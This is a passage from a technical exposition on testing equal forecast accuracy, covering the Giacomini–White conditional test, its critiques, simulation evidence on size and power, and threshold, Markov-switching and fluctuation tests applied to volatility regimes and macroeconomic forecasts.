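An expanding window does not solve the problem. Let the outcomes be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, let forecast A be the average of all t past outcomes, and let forecast B be 1/√t. Both have an expected loss of 1 + 1/t, so they tie on average at every date. But their midpoint equals the true mean of zero only if A is exactly −1/√t.

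In the original version of the paper, from June 2020, Zhu and Timmermann stated that the null "cannot be valid" with a rolling window.

The August 2022 revision makes a weaker claim, that the null fails "generally, though not always". It adds two counterexamples that a referee suggested. In one, the outcome follows an autoregression with coefficient ρ, and the forecasters use ρ − δ and ρ + δ, so their coefficient errors are equal and opposite. In the other, the conditional mean is the average of two moving averages, and each forecaster uses only one of them. The null can therefore hold, but only when the two methods are wrong in exactly offsetting ways.

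### A process for which the null is true

McCracken constructed an example with an estimated parameter. A is again the average of the last m outcomes and B is always zero, but the outcomes now follow

yₜ₊₁ = ½ȳₜ + εₜ₊₁,

where ȳₜ is the average of the last m outcomes and the shocks ε are independent with mean zero. The conditional mean is half of A's forecast, which is the midpoint between A and B. The loss differential is −2ȳₜεₜ₊₁, and its expected value is zero whatever ȳₜ is.

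The example works only if A's window matches the one in the process. Suppose the outcomes depend on a 25-day average but A uses 50 days. If the 25-day average is 0.4 and the 50-day average is 0.2, the conditional mean is 0.2. A's forecast then equals the conditional mean, and B's expected loss is higher by 0.04.

McCracken's example for a forecaster who estimates the mean only once is even odder, because the process has to change when estimation ends. From then on, the outcomes fluctuate around half of the forecaster's estimate. McCracken concedes that such processes are very unlikely in economic data, and he did not find an example for a broader set of regression models.

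He illustrates how strange the null is with three banks' forecasts of monthly US inflation. Suppose Morgan Stanley has the same conditional accuracy as both J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs, but its forecast always differs from theirs. If the conditional mean is 0.2% and Morgan Stanley forecasts 0.1%, the other two must both forecast 0.3%. Their forecasts must therefore be identical every month. By contrast, all three banks could easily have the same average accuracy.

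Under squared error, forecasts tie conditionally only if they are the same distance from the conditional mean, so at most two different forecasts can tie, one above the mean and one below. In a study that compares many models with a benchmark, such as Granziera and Sekhposyan's study of 117 models, all the models could tie conditionally with the benchmark only if, at each date, every model gave either the benchmark's forecast or the same single alternative.

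### Conditioning only on the regime

The midpoint argument requires both forecasts to be in the information set, so Zhu and Timmermann's proofs do not cover the smaller sets that Giacomini and White also allow. If the only conditioning variable is the volatility regime, the null requires only that the mean loss difference be zero in both regimes.

Ordinary forecasts can satisfy the null of equal conditional accuracy. The midpoint between the two forecasts may be too high on some days and too low on others, as long as its error multiplied by the gap between the forecasts averages zero within each regime.

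For example, let A always forecast 1 and B always forecast 3. In both regimes, the conditional mean is 2.5 on half the days and 1.5 on the other half, and the forecaster knows which value applies each day. B's expected loss is 2 lower than A's when the conditional mean is 2.5 and 2 higher when it is 1.5. The mean loss difference is therefore zero in each regime, so the regime-only null is true even though the full conditional null is false every day.

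The weaker null permits serial correlation, which can badly distort a test that uses the simple variance. Suppose the conditional mean in this example has a 5% chance of switching each day, independently of the regime, and the noise around it has a variance of 1. If the regimes persist as in the earlier Markov-switching example, the long-run variance of the products is about 3.4 times the simple estimate for high volatility and 4.3 times for calm markets. A nominal 5% test with h = (1, S) and the simple variance would then reject the regime-only null in about 46% of large samples, even though it is true.

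If the conditional mean were drawn independently each day, the differentials would be uncorrelated and the simple variance would be correct, although the full null would still be false. The right variance therefore depends on whether the products of the test function and the loss differential are correlated over time. They are uncorrelated in the running example, so its Wald statistic of 17.8 is also valid evidence against the regime-only null. With real forecasts, a researcher has to allow for such correlation.

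According to Zhu and Timmermann, Giacomini and White prefer the simple variance because it gives the test more power, but in the fifth comment of their 2006 article they permit a HAC estimator when, for example, loss differentials are positively correlated. The usual cutoff at τ − 1 periods does not help here because it omits every covariance for one-step forecasts, so Shin drops it in exploratory work.

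A HAC estimator is adequate only if it includes enough lags. Zhu and Timmermann use a textbook rule of 0.75 times the cube root of the sample size, which gives about six lags for 500 forecasts. In the example above, a Newey–West estimator with six lags would capture only about half of the long-run variance.

### Testing a null that is almost certainly false

McCracken finds it strange even to consider testing the full null for the banks' forecasts. He also considers the reply that a false null is not a problem, since tests exist to reject false hypotheses. He argues that the test should then have substantial power, but in his simulations it generally did not.

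Exact equality is also implausible for average accuracy, and researchers still use the Diebold–Mariano test. Equal average accuracy is a single equation, which the right window length or parameter value can satisfy. The full conditional null is less plausible because it requires a separate equation to hold for every state of the information set.

Even when the null hypothesis of equal conditional accuracy is false, the departure from it may be small. In the example with a 25-day average and a mean of 0.2, the predictable part of the loss differential accounts for only 1% of its variance if the outcomes are normally distributed. More generally, when a forecast based on an m-day average has the same average loss as a forecast of zero, the share is 1/(4m + 1), or 0.1% for a 250-day window. Proof that relative accuracy is predictable in principle is therefore little evidence that anyone could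 profit from predicting it.

Zhu and Timmermann suggest testing the midpoint condition directly by checking whether the error of the average forecast is predictable. They compared a constant-mean forecast with a four-lag autoregression for US inflation and GDP growth, using ten-year rolling windows. With the previous error of the average forecast as the test function, the usual test statistics were 1.45 for inflation and 0.24 for GDP growth, both insignificant, while the midpoint statistics were 4.56 and 2.27, both above the critical value of 1.96. When they used the previous gap between the forecasts instead, only the midpoint test for inflation was significant.

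This is less of a new test than it seems. If ξ is the error of the average forecast, the factorisation gives

d = −2(a − b)ξ.

Testing ξ with a test function g is therefore the same as testing the loss differential with g/(a − b). Zhu and Timmermann's results show how much the choice of test function matters, and that the gap between the forecasts should be considered as one. The formula also implies that when the average of the two forecasts is likely to be too low, the higher forecast has the lower expected loss.

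For volatility regimes, the regime-only null usually fits the researcher's question better, and rejecting it is informative because the null could have been true. A risk manager who would not switch forecasts for a difference below 0.15 can also compare the confidence intervals for the regime means with that margin. In the running example, the interval for B's lead in high volatility is entirely above 0.15, but the interval for A's lead in calm markets extends both above and below it.

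## How reliable is the test in samples of realistic size?

The chi-squared critical values are approximations that improve as the number of forecasts grows. To check their accuracy with a few dozen or a few hundred forecasts, econometricians generate thousands of artificial samples in which the null is true and count how often the test rejects it. The rejection rate depends on which null the artificial data satisfy and which variance estimator the test uses, so results for the Giacomini–White test can differ widely between simulations without contradicting each other.

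### The conditional null

Giacomini and White simulated the one-step conditional test in their 2003 working paper, using h = (1, dₜ) and the simple variance. They made the null true by setting each outcome to the midpoint of two inflation forecasts plus noise. Their series had 468 months, so estimation windows of 36 to 360 months left between 432 and 108 forecasts. At a nominal 10% level, the test's size was about right, though it tended to reject slightly too rarely. Neither the window length nor the amount of noise made much difference.

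To study power, they set the expected loss differential to ρ times the most recent differential. With 128 to 308 forecasts, the test rejected more than half the time once ρ reached 0.15 to 0.2. This is a favourable case, because the test function contains the variable that predicts the differential. The result is a poor guide to power under volatility regimes because, as noted earlier, the latest differential carries little information about them.

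McCracken objects that the simulations in the published article generate loss differentials directly, without a data process and a forecaster who estimates parameters from it. His 2020 simulations use the process from the previous section, in which each outcome is half a rolling average plus noise, and the two forecasts are that average and zero. He used the simple variance one step ahead and a Newey–West estimator at longer horizons. The table shows how often a nominal 5% Wald test with h = (1, dₜ) rejected the true conditional null when the window was 75 observations:

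| Horizon | 25 forecasts | 75 forecasts | 175 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 11% | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| 3 steps | 25% | 16% | 13% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 40% | 16% | 12% | 8% |

The small number of usable observations helps explain the 40%. At a 12-step horizon, using a lagged loss differential removes 12 of the 25 observations, which leaves only 13 products for estimating a 2 × 2 long-run variance matrix. With a constant test function, McCracken's t-test of the same null had a size of 4% to 7% one step ahead, across all his windows and sample sizes. At 12 steps with 25 forecasts, it rejected the null in 17% to 19% of samples.

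For one-step-ahead forecasts, the conditional test has roughly the right size with about 100 forecasts or more. For year-ahead forecasts from monthly data, the rejection rate is still more than twice its nominal level with 175 forecasts.

### How to read the low power

McCracken then made the null hypothesis false by using the wrong window to produce the forecasts. For one-step-ahead forecasts, the Wald test rejected the null in at most 17% of samples with 175 or fewer forecasts, and in 5% to 67% of samples with 1,000. He concludes that power is typically low.

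These departures from the null are very small, however. When outcomes depend on a 175-day average and A uses a 25-day one, A's extra estimation noise gives B the lower average loss, but B's lead is only about 0.08 standard deviations of the daily differential. Under the usual large-sample formula, a t-test would reject in about 18% of samples with 175 forecasts and 71% with 1,000. McCracken's t-test rejected in 20% and 77%. Any test of average loss would have needed over 1,000 forecasts to detect such a small lead reliably. In the running example, B's lead in high volatility is 0.40 standard deviations, and McCracken's results do not suggest that the test would miss it.

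The test had high power in one case from the same simulations. McCracken generated outcomes whose shocks overlapped over three periods, but had the forecaster predict one step ahead as if the shocks did not overlap. Neighbouring shocks had a correlation of about 0.48. With 75 forecasts, the Wald test with the lagged differential rejected in 78% to 90% of samples, while the t-test rejected in only 13% to 18%. As with regimes, the test had power because its test function matched the departure from the null hypothesis.

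### The unconditional null without a correction for serial correlation

The most alarming rejection rates in this literature belong to a different null. Zhu and Timmermann simulated forecasts that tie only on average, using the now familiar pair of a rolling average and a forecast of zero, and set the true mean to 1/√m for a window of m. They tested the unconditional null with a constant test function. The shocks came from a reversed lognormal distribution, which produces many small positive values and an occasional large negative one. Each entry below is the rejection rate of a nominal 5% test in 10,000 samples, for the middle of their three degrees of skewness:

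| Window | Forecasts | Simple variance | Newey–West | Subsample t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 26% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 25% | 12% | 5% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 24% | 7% | 5% |
| 30 | 100 | 10% | 12% | 5% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 30 | 20,000 | 12% | 9% | 5% |

The simple variance fails because a large negative shock hurts A's accuracy twice. On the day the shock arrives, A's forecast is usually above zero, so it misses by more than B's. The shock then stays in A's window for the next m days and distorts its forecasts. A therefore tends to do badly on consecutive days, and the simple variance doesn't account for this correlation. With the most skewed shocks, the test using this variance rejected in up to 56% of samples.

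With symmetric shocks the error reverses, and the test rejects too rarely. If A's estimate is too high, a positive shock makes today's forecast look better but pushes tomorrow's estimate further from the truth. Zhu and Timmermann's formula for the limiting variance implies that, with normal shocks and a window of 25, a nominal 5% test using the simple variance would reject in only about 0.7% of large samples.

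None of these figures measures the size of the conditional test, since the conditional null is false in this design.

A HAC estimator is the right remedy in principle, but in McCracken's 2019 simulations of rolling windows, the better choice of lags depended on sample size. Including as many lags as the window requires gave better size than a short cutoff in large samples but worse size in small ones. With a compromise rule, the one-step unconditional test rejected in 7% to 9% of samples with 25 forecasts and about 3% of those with 1,000.

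### The subsample t-test

Zhu and Timmermann's alternative, which they adapt from work by Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller, avoids estimating the correlation. The researcher cuts the loss differentials into K consecutive blocks, averages each block, and runs an ordinary t-test on the K averages with K − 1 degrees of freedom. If the blocks are long compared with how long the serial correlation lasts, the averages are nearly independent, and the spread between them reflects any correlation within the blocks. The method assumes the differentials are stationary, meaning their distribution does not change over time.

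The table shows that its size for K = 2 is close to 5% almost everywhere, though it reached 12% with the most skewed shocks, a window of 3 and 100 forecasts. But two blocks leave one degree of freedom and a critical value of 12.7, so the test rejects only if the two half-sample means have the same sign and the larger exceeds the smaller by less than about 17%. Its power is about 17% where a t-test with a known variance has 80%. Ten blocks would raise its power to about 70%, provided that each block is still long enough. Zhu and Timmermann report size but not power, so their table makes K = 2 look better than it is.

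### A statistic that diverges under its own null

McCracken's counterexample to the unconditional test, published as a note in *Econometrica* in July 2020, concerns the fixed estimation scheme, in which forecasters estimate their parameters only once.

In the earlier example, the true mean is 0.2, the shocks are normal with variance 1, and the mean is estimated once, from the first 25 outcomes. Every day's differential depends on that estimate, so the differentials on any two days have a correlation of about 1%, however far apart the days are. A sample of 1,000 days contains almost half a million pairs of days, and their covariances together contribute about ten times as much to the variance of the mean differential as the variances of the individual days do. A HAC estimator that stops after a few lags misses nearly all of that contribution.

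If A's estimate is 0.5, its expected loss exceeds B's by 0.05 on every later day. The differentials have a standard deviation of 1, so the expected t-statistic is 1.6 after 1,000 forecasts and 5.0 after 10,000. McCracken's 2019 simulations of this case used a Newey–West variance, and the nominal 5% test rejected in 15% of samples with 25 forecasts, 24% with 75, 39% with 175 and 70% with 1,000.

McCracken suspects that Giacomini and White misapplied a lemma about functions of a fixed number of neighbouring observations. Under the fixed scheme, each differential depends on the first m observations and the newest one, which moves further from them as the sample grows. The counterexample also refutes Diebold's 2015 claim that the Diebold–Mariano statistic must be asymptotically normal if the differential's mean, variance and autocovariances are stable over time. All three are stable in the counterexample,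 but the autocovariances do not decay to zero as the lag increases.

The conditional test remained reliable when McCracken simulated a process that satisfied the conditional null under the fixed scheme. The one-step t-test rejected the null in 5% to 7% of samples.

Expanding windows cause a milder distortion. In Zhu and Timmermann's earlier example, where A is the average of all t past outcomes and B is 1/√t, the simple-variance t-statistic converges, but its limiting distribution is not normal. If forecasting begins after 10% of the sample, a test using a critical value of 1.96 rejects a true unconditional null 23% of the time, and the correct critical value is 3.77. If forecasting begins halfway through, the rejection rate is 16% and the correct critical value is 2.70.

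### Self-normalised tests

Chen and Lai address the other weak point, forecasts several steps ahead, for which even the conditional test needs a HAC estimator. Their tests divide the mean product by a measure of how much the product's running total fluctuates, so the long-run variance cancels.

For a single test variable, the statistic is the square of the ratio between the sum of the products and the range of a running total. The running total starts at zero and adds each day's product minus the sample mean. Its range is the difference between its highest and lowest points, including the initial zero. With the five squared-error differentials from the first section and h = 1, the sum is 4. The running total goes 0.2, −1.6, 0.6, −3.2, 0, so its range is 3.8, and the statistic is (4/3.8)² = 1.11, below the 5% critical value of 3.07.

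Positive serial correlation makes the plain sum more variable, but it also widens the range of the running total, by the same factor in large samples. Their ratio therefore has the same limiting distribution whatever the correlation, and Chen and Lai obtain its critical values by simulation. A real lead raises the sum but not the range, because subtracting the mean removes the lead from the running total. With several test variables, a matrix built from the running totals replaces the range, and the 5% critical value for two variables is 103.1.

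The method costs some power. If a t-test with a known variance has 80% power in large samples, the one-variable statistic has about 71%.

Chen and Lai's regime design is the c(S − p) model described earlier. Setting c = 0 makes the conditional null true. The table gives rejection rates at a nominal 5% level for h = (1, S) when one day in five is turbulent:

| Forecasts | HAC, two steps | Self-normalised, two steps | HAC, three steps | Self-normalised, three steps |
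|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 12.5% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 10.2% | 4.8% |
| 200 | 7.9% | 4.7% | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| 400 | 7.5% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 4.8% |

The gap widens when a persistent continuous predictor replaces S. With 50 forecasts and a predictor whose autocorrelation is 0.8, the HAC version rejected in 16.3% of samples and the self-normalised version in 5.8%. Chen and Lai list this result under two-step forecasts, but the horizon labels may be swapped, because they write that the distortion grows with the horizon while their tables for this design show it shrinking.

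One of the unconditional tests with the flat rejection rates described earlier is self-normalised, so the variance estimator does not cause the flatness. The conditional HAC test sometimes rejects more often than the self-normalised one. Chen and Lai attribute this partly to the HAC test's excess rejections under the null.

There are three reasons for caution. The HAC tests used the default settings of an R package, so the comparison does not show how well a better-tuned estimator, such as one that stops at the known overlap, would do. The one-variable version with h = S also rejected too often, in 9.1% of samples at two steps with 50 forecasts. Finally, Chen and Lai drew S independently each day, whereas real volatility regimes persist.

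The power of the one-variable version depends heavily on how persistent turbulence is. In the running example, the products with h = S sum to 40. If the 100 turbulent days are scattered at random, the range is typically about 13 and the statistic about 9, well above 3.07. If they form a single spell, the running total must move by at least 80% of the sum during that spell, so the statistic cannot exceed (1/0.8)² = 1.56. The test can then never reject, however large B's lead. This is a severe loss of power, although one crisis is arguably only one piece of evidence.

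### When the target is a noisy proxy

Squared-error and QLIKE comparisons of volatility forecasts remain valid when a noisy proxy replaces true volatility, as long as the proxy is right on average given what was known beforehand, but the noise reduces the test's power.

Given forecasts a and b, the squared-error differential depends on the proxy y only through the term −2y(a − b), so its variance is 4(a − b)² times the proxy's variance. Suppose that a day's true variance fluctuates unpredictably around 1 with a variance of 0.3, and that returns within the day are normal. The realised variance from 78 five-minute returns then has a variance of 0.33, and the squared daily return has a variance of 2.9. If A forecasts 1.2 and B correctly forecasts the mean of 1, B's expected squared error is 0.04 lower than A's with either proxy. A t-test needs about 260 days for 80% power with the realised variance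 and about 2,280 with the squared return.

With a loss outside the Bregman family, the noise can change the ranking of the forecasts. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median of a squared normal return is 0.45 times the return's variance. If the true variance is 1, a forecast of 0.45 therefore beats the correct forecast of 1 when both are scored against squared returns. More data make this wrong ranking more statistically significant, which is why larger samples made the problem worse in Hoga and Dimitriadis's simulations.

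They also tested forecasts of US GDP growth from a survey of professional forecasters. Forecasts made one quarter ahead should be more accurate than those made two or four quarters ahead. The evidence for this was stronger when the researchers measured growth with a series that combines spending and income data, which they consider more precise than either source alone. The evidence was similarly stronger with revised GDP figures than with early ones.

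The proxy must be right on average within each regime. If realised variance leaves out overnight price moves, and these make up a larger share of the day's variance in turbulent markets, the proxy understates variance by more when S = 1, which favours whichever forecast is lower. A conditional test could reject for this reason alone. Noise also tends to rise with volatility, so the proxy is usually least precise in the regime with the fewest days.

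### How many days each regime needs

For a single regime, the necessary sample depends on the lead measured in standard deviations of that regime's loss differential. The table assumes one-step forecasts, uncorrelated differentials, h = S and a target of 80% power at the 5% level:

| B's lead, in standard deviations | High-volatility days needed | Years of trading if 20% of days qualify | Years if 5% qualify |
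|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 785 | 16 | 62 |
| 0.2 | 196 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 1 | 4 |

The standard deviation is the figure researchers are most likely to underestimate. If it is 3 in high volatility instead of 1, the running example's lead of 0.40 is only 0.13 standard deviations, and the test needs about 440 turbulent days instead of 50. That is nearly nine years of data if 20% of days are turbulent.

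Small regimes also affect size, in a direction that depends on the formula. Giacomini and White's variance uses the squared differentials themselves, while a robust regression uses squared residuals, which are smaller. If the differentials are independent and normal, a nominal 5% test with h = S rejects a true null at these rates:

| High-volatility days | Giacomini–White variance | Regression residuals |
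|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2% | 15% |
| 10 | 4.2% | 9.6% |
| 25 | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 5.4% |

When a regime has fewer than about 25 days, the original formula is safer than the regression, unless the regression uses critical values from the t-distribution.

Neither formula helps if the differentials are very skewed. Suppose A beats B by 0.1 on 49 out of 50 turbulent days and loses by 4.9 on the other, and nobody can predict which day that will be. The expected differential is zero, but a sample of 25 turbulent days has a 60% chance of containing no large loss, and a sample of 100 has a 13% chance. In those samples A wins every day and the test rejects in its favour. An estimate cannot account for extreme days missing from the sample, which is a reason to distrust a record without large losses from a short crisis.

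The test's reliability depends on the number of separate spells as well as the number of days. In the Markov-switching example, a turbulent spell lasts 20 days on average, so 100 turbulent days make up about five spells. Suppose B's lead averages zero over all possible spells but varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.4, perhaps because crises have different causes. The two forecasts are then equally accurate on average given only the regime, but a nominal 5% test with the simple variance would reject equal accuracy in about 30% of samples with five spells of 20 days.

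A researcher can guard against this by averaging the differentials within each spell and running a t-test on the five averages, an approach similar to the subsample test. The critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.78. If B's lead is the same 0.40 in every spell, the power is still about 85%, compared with 98% for the test based on daily observations. With two spells, the critical value is 12.7, and the test would detect hardly any realistic lead.

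## What if the boundary between regimes is unknown?

A researcher may suspect that relative accuracy depends on volatility without knowing the volatility level at which it changes. The critical value of 5.99 applies to an indicator set in advance, so it is not valid if the researcher searches for the threshold, but a test can account for the search.

### Why the search breaks the chi-squared distribution

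Let v be a continuous measure of volatility, such as the VIX, and let S = 1 when v is at or above a threshold γ. The threshold model for the loss differential is

dₜ₊₁ = μ + θSₜ + uₜ₊₁,

where u is noise with mean zero. The expected differential is μ in calm markets and μ + θ in high volatility. If the null is true, μ and θ are both zero and γ drops out of the equation. The usual theory for Wald statistics assumes that every estimate approaches a true value as the sample grows, but under the null γ has no true value. Its estimate falls wherever chance makes the two groups of days look most different.

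In large samples, the statistic at any single threshold still has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, but the largest statistic across many thresholds does not. Suppose a researcher tries every threshold between the 15th and 85th percentiles of v, and the spread of the loss differential is unrelated to v. If the null is true, the maximum exceeds 5.99, the 5% critical value for a single threshold, in about a quarter of large samples. The correct 5% critical value for the maximum is about 10.3.

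The running example would still be significant after this correction, since its robust regression statistic is 20.0 at the true threshold. If B instead led by 0.28 on the 100 high-volatility days and had no lead on the other 400, the statistic would be only 7.8. That would be significant if the researcher had fixed the threshold beforehand, but not if the researcher had searched for it.

The critical value of 10.3 does not apply in every case. Statistics at neighbouring thresholds are correlated because they use mostly the same data, and the correlation depends on how the variance of the loss differential changes with v. Researchers therefore simulate the critical value for each application.

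### The threshold test

Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, build on a method by Bruce Hansen for parameters that exist only when the null is false. Hansen's test leaves the mean unrestricted under the null. Odendahl and colleagues instead test μ = θ = 0, so they can also detect a lead that is the same in every state. For one-step forecasts, the test works as follows:

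1. Take every value of v between its 15th and 85th percentiles as a candidate threshold. With 500 forecasts, this leaves at least about 75 on each side.
2. At each candidate, regress the loss differential on a constant and S, and compute the robust Wald statistic for both coefficients.
3. Combine the statistics into one number. The options are their maximum, their average, and an exponentially weighted average that gives more influence to large values.
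4. Multiply each day's regression residuals by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, using the same draw at every candidate threshold. Recompute the Wald statistics from these products and combine them as before.
5. Repeat step 4 several thousand times. The 95th percentile of the results is the 5% critical value.

Using the same draws at every threshold preserves the correlation between the statistics. For forecasts several periods ahead, Odendahl and colleagues average neighbouring draws to allow for serial correlation. The search can also cover several candidate state variables, as long as the simulation repeats the whole search.

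Relative accuracy may change gradually instead of jumping. A smooth version of the test replaces S with

G = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(v − γ))),

where τ controls the speed of the change. With γ = 25 and τ = 0.5, G is 0.08 when the VIX is 20, 0.50 when it is 25 and 0.92 when it is 30. Another version uses G = 1 − exp(−τ(v − γ)²), which rises as v moves away from γ in either direction. It suits a pattern that James Stock and Mark Watson found in US inflation forecasts. Models based on unemployment did better than a benchmark when unemployment was more than 1.5 percentage points above or below its normal level. With either smooth version, the search covers τ as well as γ.

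The choice between the maximum and the average matters in short samples. In simulations of the hard threshold with 50 forecasts, the nominal 5% test rejected a true null in 13% to 14% of samples with the maximum and in about 10% with the average. With 200 forecasts, both rejected in 6% to 7%. When each forecast was more accurate in one state and the two were equally accurate overall, the power of the threshold test rose quickly with the size of the accuracy differences, while the unconditional test's rejection rate stayed near 5%. When one forecast was more accurate by the same amount in both states, the unconditional test tended to be the most powerful, but the averaged threshold test was nearly as powerful.

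The theory assumes stationary data, which is a stricter condition than Giacomini and White require. The threshold estimate uses the whole evaluation sample, so a forecaster could not have known it when making the forecasts. The test is still valid because its critical values account for the search over thresholds.

### Two applications

The first application is to forecasts of the US equity premium, the return on shares minus the return on safe assets. Forecast A is the average premium over the previous 20 years. Forecast B comes from a regression on one predictor, estimated over the same 20 years. Odendahl and colleagues tried seven predictors on 552 monthly forecasts from 1966 to 2011, with real GDP growth as the state variable.

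One predictor was the term spread, the gap between long-term government bond yields and the Treasury bill rate. It hardly helped on average, since B's mean squared error was only 0.8% below A's. The unconditional test gave a p-value of 0.57, and the fluctuation test, which compares accuracy over rolling subsamples, did not reject equal accuracy at the 10% level either. The threshold test rejected it, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.03. B was more accurate in the 41% of months when growth was below a threshold slightly under its average.

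The second application compares forecasts of monthly US industrial production from 1971 to 2019. Forecast A uses only past production, and B adds one of eight other predictors. The state variable is a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago index of financial conditions, which is positive when credit and other conditions are tighter than average. Two predictors helped when conditions were tight: the ratio of job vacancies to unemployed people, and new orders for durable goods. The table gives p-values for the version of the threshold test that uses the maximum:

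| Predictor added in B | State in which B did better | Share of months | B's squared error relative to A's in that state | In the other state | p-value, unconditional | p-value, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term spread | Low GDP growth | 41% | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.020 |
| Vacancy ratio | Tight financial conditions | 36% | 0.94 | 1.09 | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| New orders | Tight financial conditions | 16% | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.039 | 0.004 |

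For new orders, the unconditional test rejected in favour of A because B's squared error was 4% higher over the whole period. A forecaster who relied on that result would have discarded a predictor that helped in the tightest sixth of months. The vacancy result is harder to interpret because the coefficient estimates imply that B was slightly better on average, but the squared errors imply that it was slightly worse. Both measures show a gain in tight conditions.

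New orders also show how much the boundary can matter. In months when the financial index was above zero, the conventional dividing line, the t-statistic for B's lead was 0.26. Above the estimated threshold of 0.77, it was 2.17. Comparing 2.17 with the usual critical value of 1.96 overstates the evidence, because the threshold was found by searching for large statistics. The p-value of 0.004 accounts for that search.

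The p-value does not account for the search over predictors. A Bonferroni correction for eight predictors raises it to 0.03, which is still significant, but the same correction raises the vacancy ratio's p-value to 0.17. The corrected p-value for the term spread, one of seven predictors, is 0.14. Earlier research had found that the term spread helps in recessions, which makes a chance result less likely. The new-orders result depends on the estimation window, since its p-value rises to 0.115 when the window is 15 years instead of ten.

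Timing is also a problem, because Odendahl and colleagues used GDP estimates published in January 2021, which an investor in 1975 did not have. They report the same result with other vintages of the data. Official recession dates would have been a poor substitute for the GDP series, because 148 of the roughly 225 months in the low-growth state fell outside recessions.

### Regimes that nobody observes

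Sometimes no available variable identifies the regime. Fossati (2017), in *Testing for State-Dependent Predictive Ability*, infers it from the loss differentials themselves with a Markov-switching model:

dₜ = μ(sₜ) + σ(sₜ)uₜ.

Each of the two unobserved states has its own mean and variance. Maximum likelihood estimates these and the probability of staying in each state. A Wald test then checks whether both means are zero, with the usual critical value of 5.99.

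The chi-squared distribution remains usable because Fossati lets the variance of the loss differential differ between regimes under the null. The regimes can then be distinguished by their variances even if both means are zero. If the variances were equal too, the regimes would not be identified under the null, just as the threshold is not.

Fossati compares 96 quarterly forecasts of US GDP growth from 1987 to 2010. Forecast A uses past growth, and B adds an index of economic activity and an estimated probability of recession. B had the lower average loss, but the unconditional t-statistic was only 1.58. The Markov-switching test statistic was 16.5. B's average loss was 24.7 lower than A's in one regime, while the mean loss differential in the other was −0.06.

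B's advantage came from four quarters in the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09. The differentials averaged 24.7 in those quarters and added up to about 99, the same as the sum over all 96 quarters. B had no such advantage in the 2001 recession, so "recession" would have been an imperfect label for the regime.

The regimes help a forecaster only if they persist, so a rejection does not necessarily mean that anyone could have predicted which forecast would do better. In the earlier example, A beats B by 0.1 on 49 days out of 50 and loses by 4.9 on the other, at random. With a little noise added, the model would tend to assign the rare losses to their own regime and the test would tend to reject, even though nothing known beforehand predicts those losses.

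Fossati estimates that the regime in which B leads has a 48% chance of continuing into the next quarter and a 2% chance of starting after a normal quarter. B's expected lead would then be about 11.8 after a quarter in that regime and 0.4 otherwise. But the 48% estimate has a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the evidence that the regime persists at all is weak.

The test also depends on the assumed distribution. Odendahl and colleagues warn that a mixture of two normal distributions can look like a single fat-tailed one, so tests for Markov switching can find regimes that do not exist. Fossati's test is less prone to this error because its null hypothesis already allows two variances, but two variances cannot account for skewness. In his simulations, the test rejected a true null in 8% to 12% of samples with 50 forecasts and in 4% to 6% of samples with 100.

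### Accuracy over calendar time

Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi's fluctuation test, published in 2010, needs neither a state variable nor a model of the regimes. It computes the average loss differential over every run of m consecutive forecasts and scales it:

Fₜ = (sum of the m differentials around date t) / (σ̂√m).

Here σ̂ is the long-run standard deviation, estimated from the whole sample. The test rejects if the largest absolute value of F exceeds a simulated critical value, which is 3.01 at the 5% level when the window covers 30% of the sample and 3.39 when it covers 10%. A plot of F shows when each forecast did better.

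This approach suits changes that develop slowly. In Rossi's example, the Federal Reserve underestimated the severity of the 2007–09 recession less than professional forecasters did, but afterwards overestimated the recovery more. A plot of F can show that the ranking reversed, but not the economic condition behind it.

The test's power depends on how the regimes are arranged in time. If the running example's 100 high-volatility days form a single spell, then without noise and with the simple variance, F reaches 3.9 with a 100-day window, which is enough to reject, but only 2.8 with a 150-day window, which is not. A HAC estimator would lower both figures. If the same days are split into five evenly spaced spells of 20, a 150-day window contains at most 40 of them. B's lead on those days and A's lead on the rest then nearly cancel out, so F reaches only 0.4. The conditional statistic with a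 known regime is 17.8 in both cases because it does not depend on the order of the days.

This explains why the fluctuation test had so little power in the simulations by Odendahl and colleagues, where the state changed at random each period. They acknowledge that it might do better with a persistent state. The test's result for the term spread also depended on the estimation window, and it rejected at the 5% level when the window was 15 years instead of 20.

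Shorter windows can find shorter episodes, but they make the test less reliable. In Fossati's example, the fluctuation test statistic was 2.23 with a window of 30% of the sample, and the test did not reject. With a window of 10%, or about ten quarters, the statistic was 3.52 and the test rejected. Giacomini and Rossi's own simulations had shown that the test rejects a true null too often with windows that short.

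### Very short episodes

A brief shock can even hide a difference that was clear without it. Suppose one of n loss differentials has a value K so large that the others are negligible. The mean is then K/n and the variance is about K²/n, so

DM = (K/n) / √(K²/n²) = 1,

however large K is. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove a general version of this result and show that it affects real comparisons. They compared estimates of current-quarter US GDP from professional forecasters with the naive assumption of no growth. For 2000–2019, the Diebold–Mariano statistic was −7.27 in favour of the professionals. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 reduced it to −1.92, which is no longer significant, even though the professionals' relative accuracy had improved.

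Iacone and colleagues recommend evaluating short periods of instability separately. If the dates of the event are known, a test by Donald Andrews compares the squared deviation of the loss differential during the event with its distribution in other periods. If the dates are unknown, a researcher can check whether the largest squared differential falls in a later monitoring period. When that period makes up 5% of a stable sample, this happens by chance about 5% of the time. Iacone and colleagues simulated samples of 80 forecasts in which one input to a single forecast became much noisier. The two methods rejected in 67% and 61% of samples, compared with 3% for the Diebold–Mariano test and 2% for the fluctuation test.

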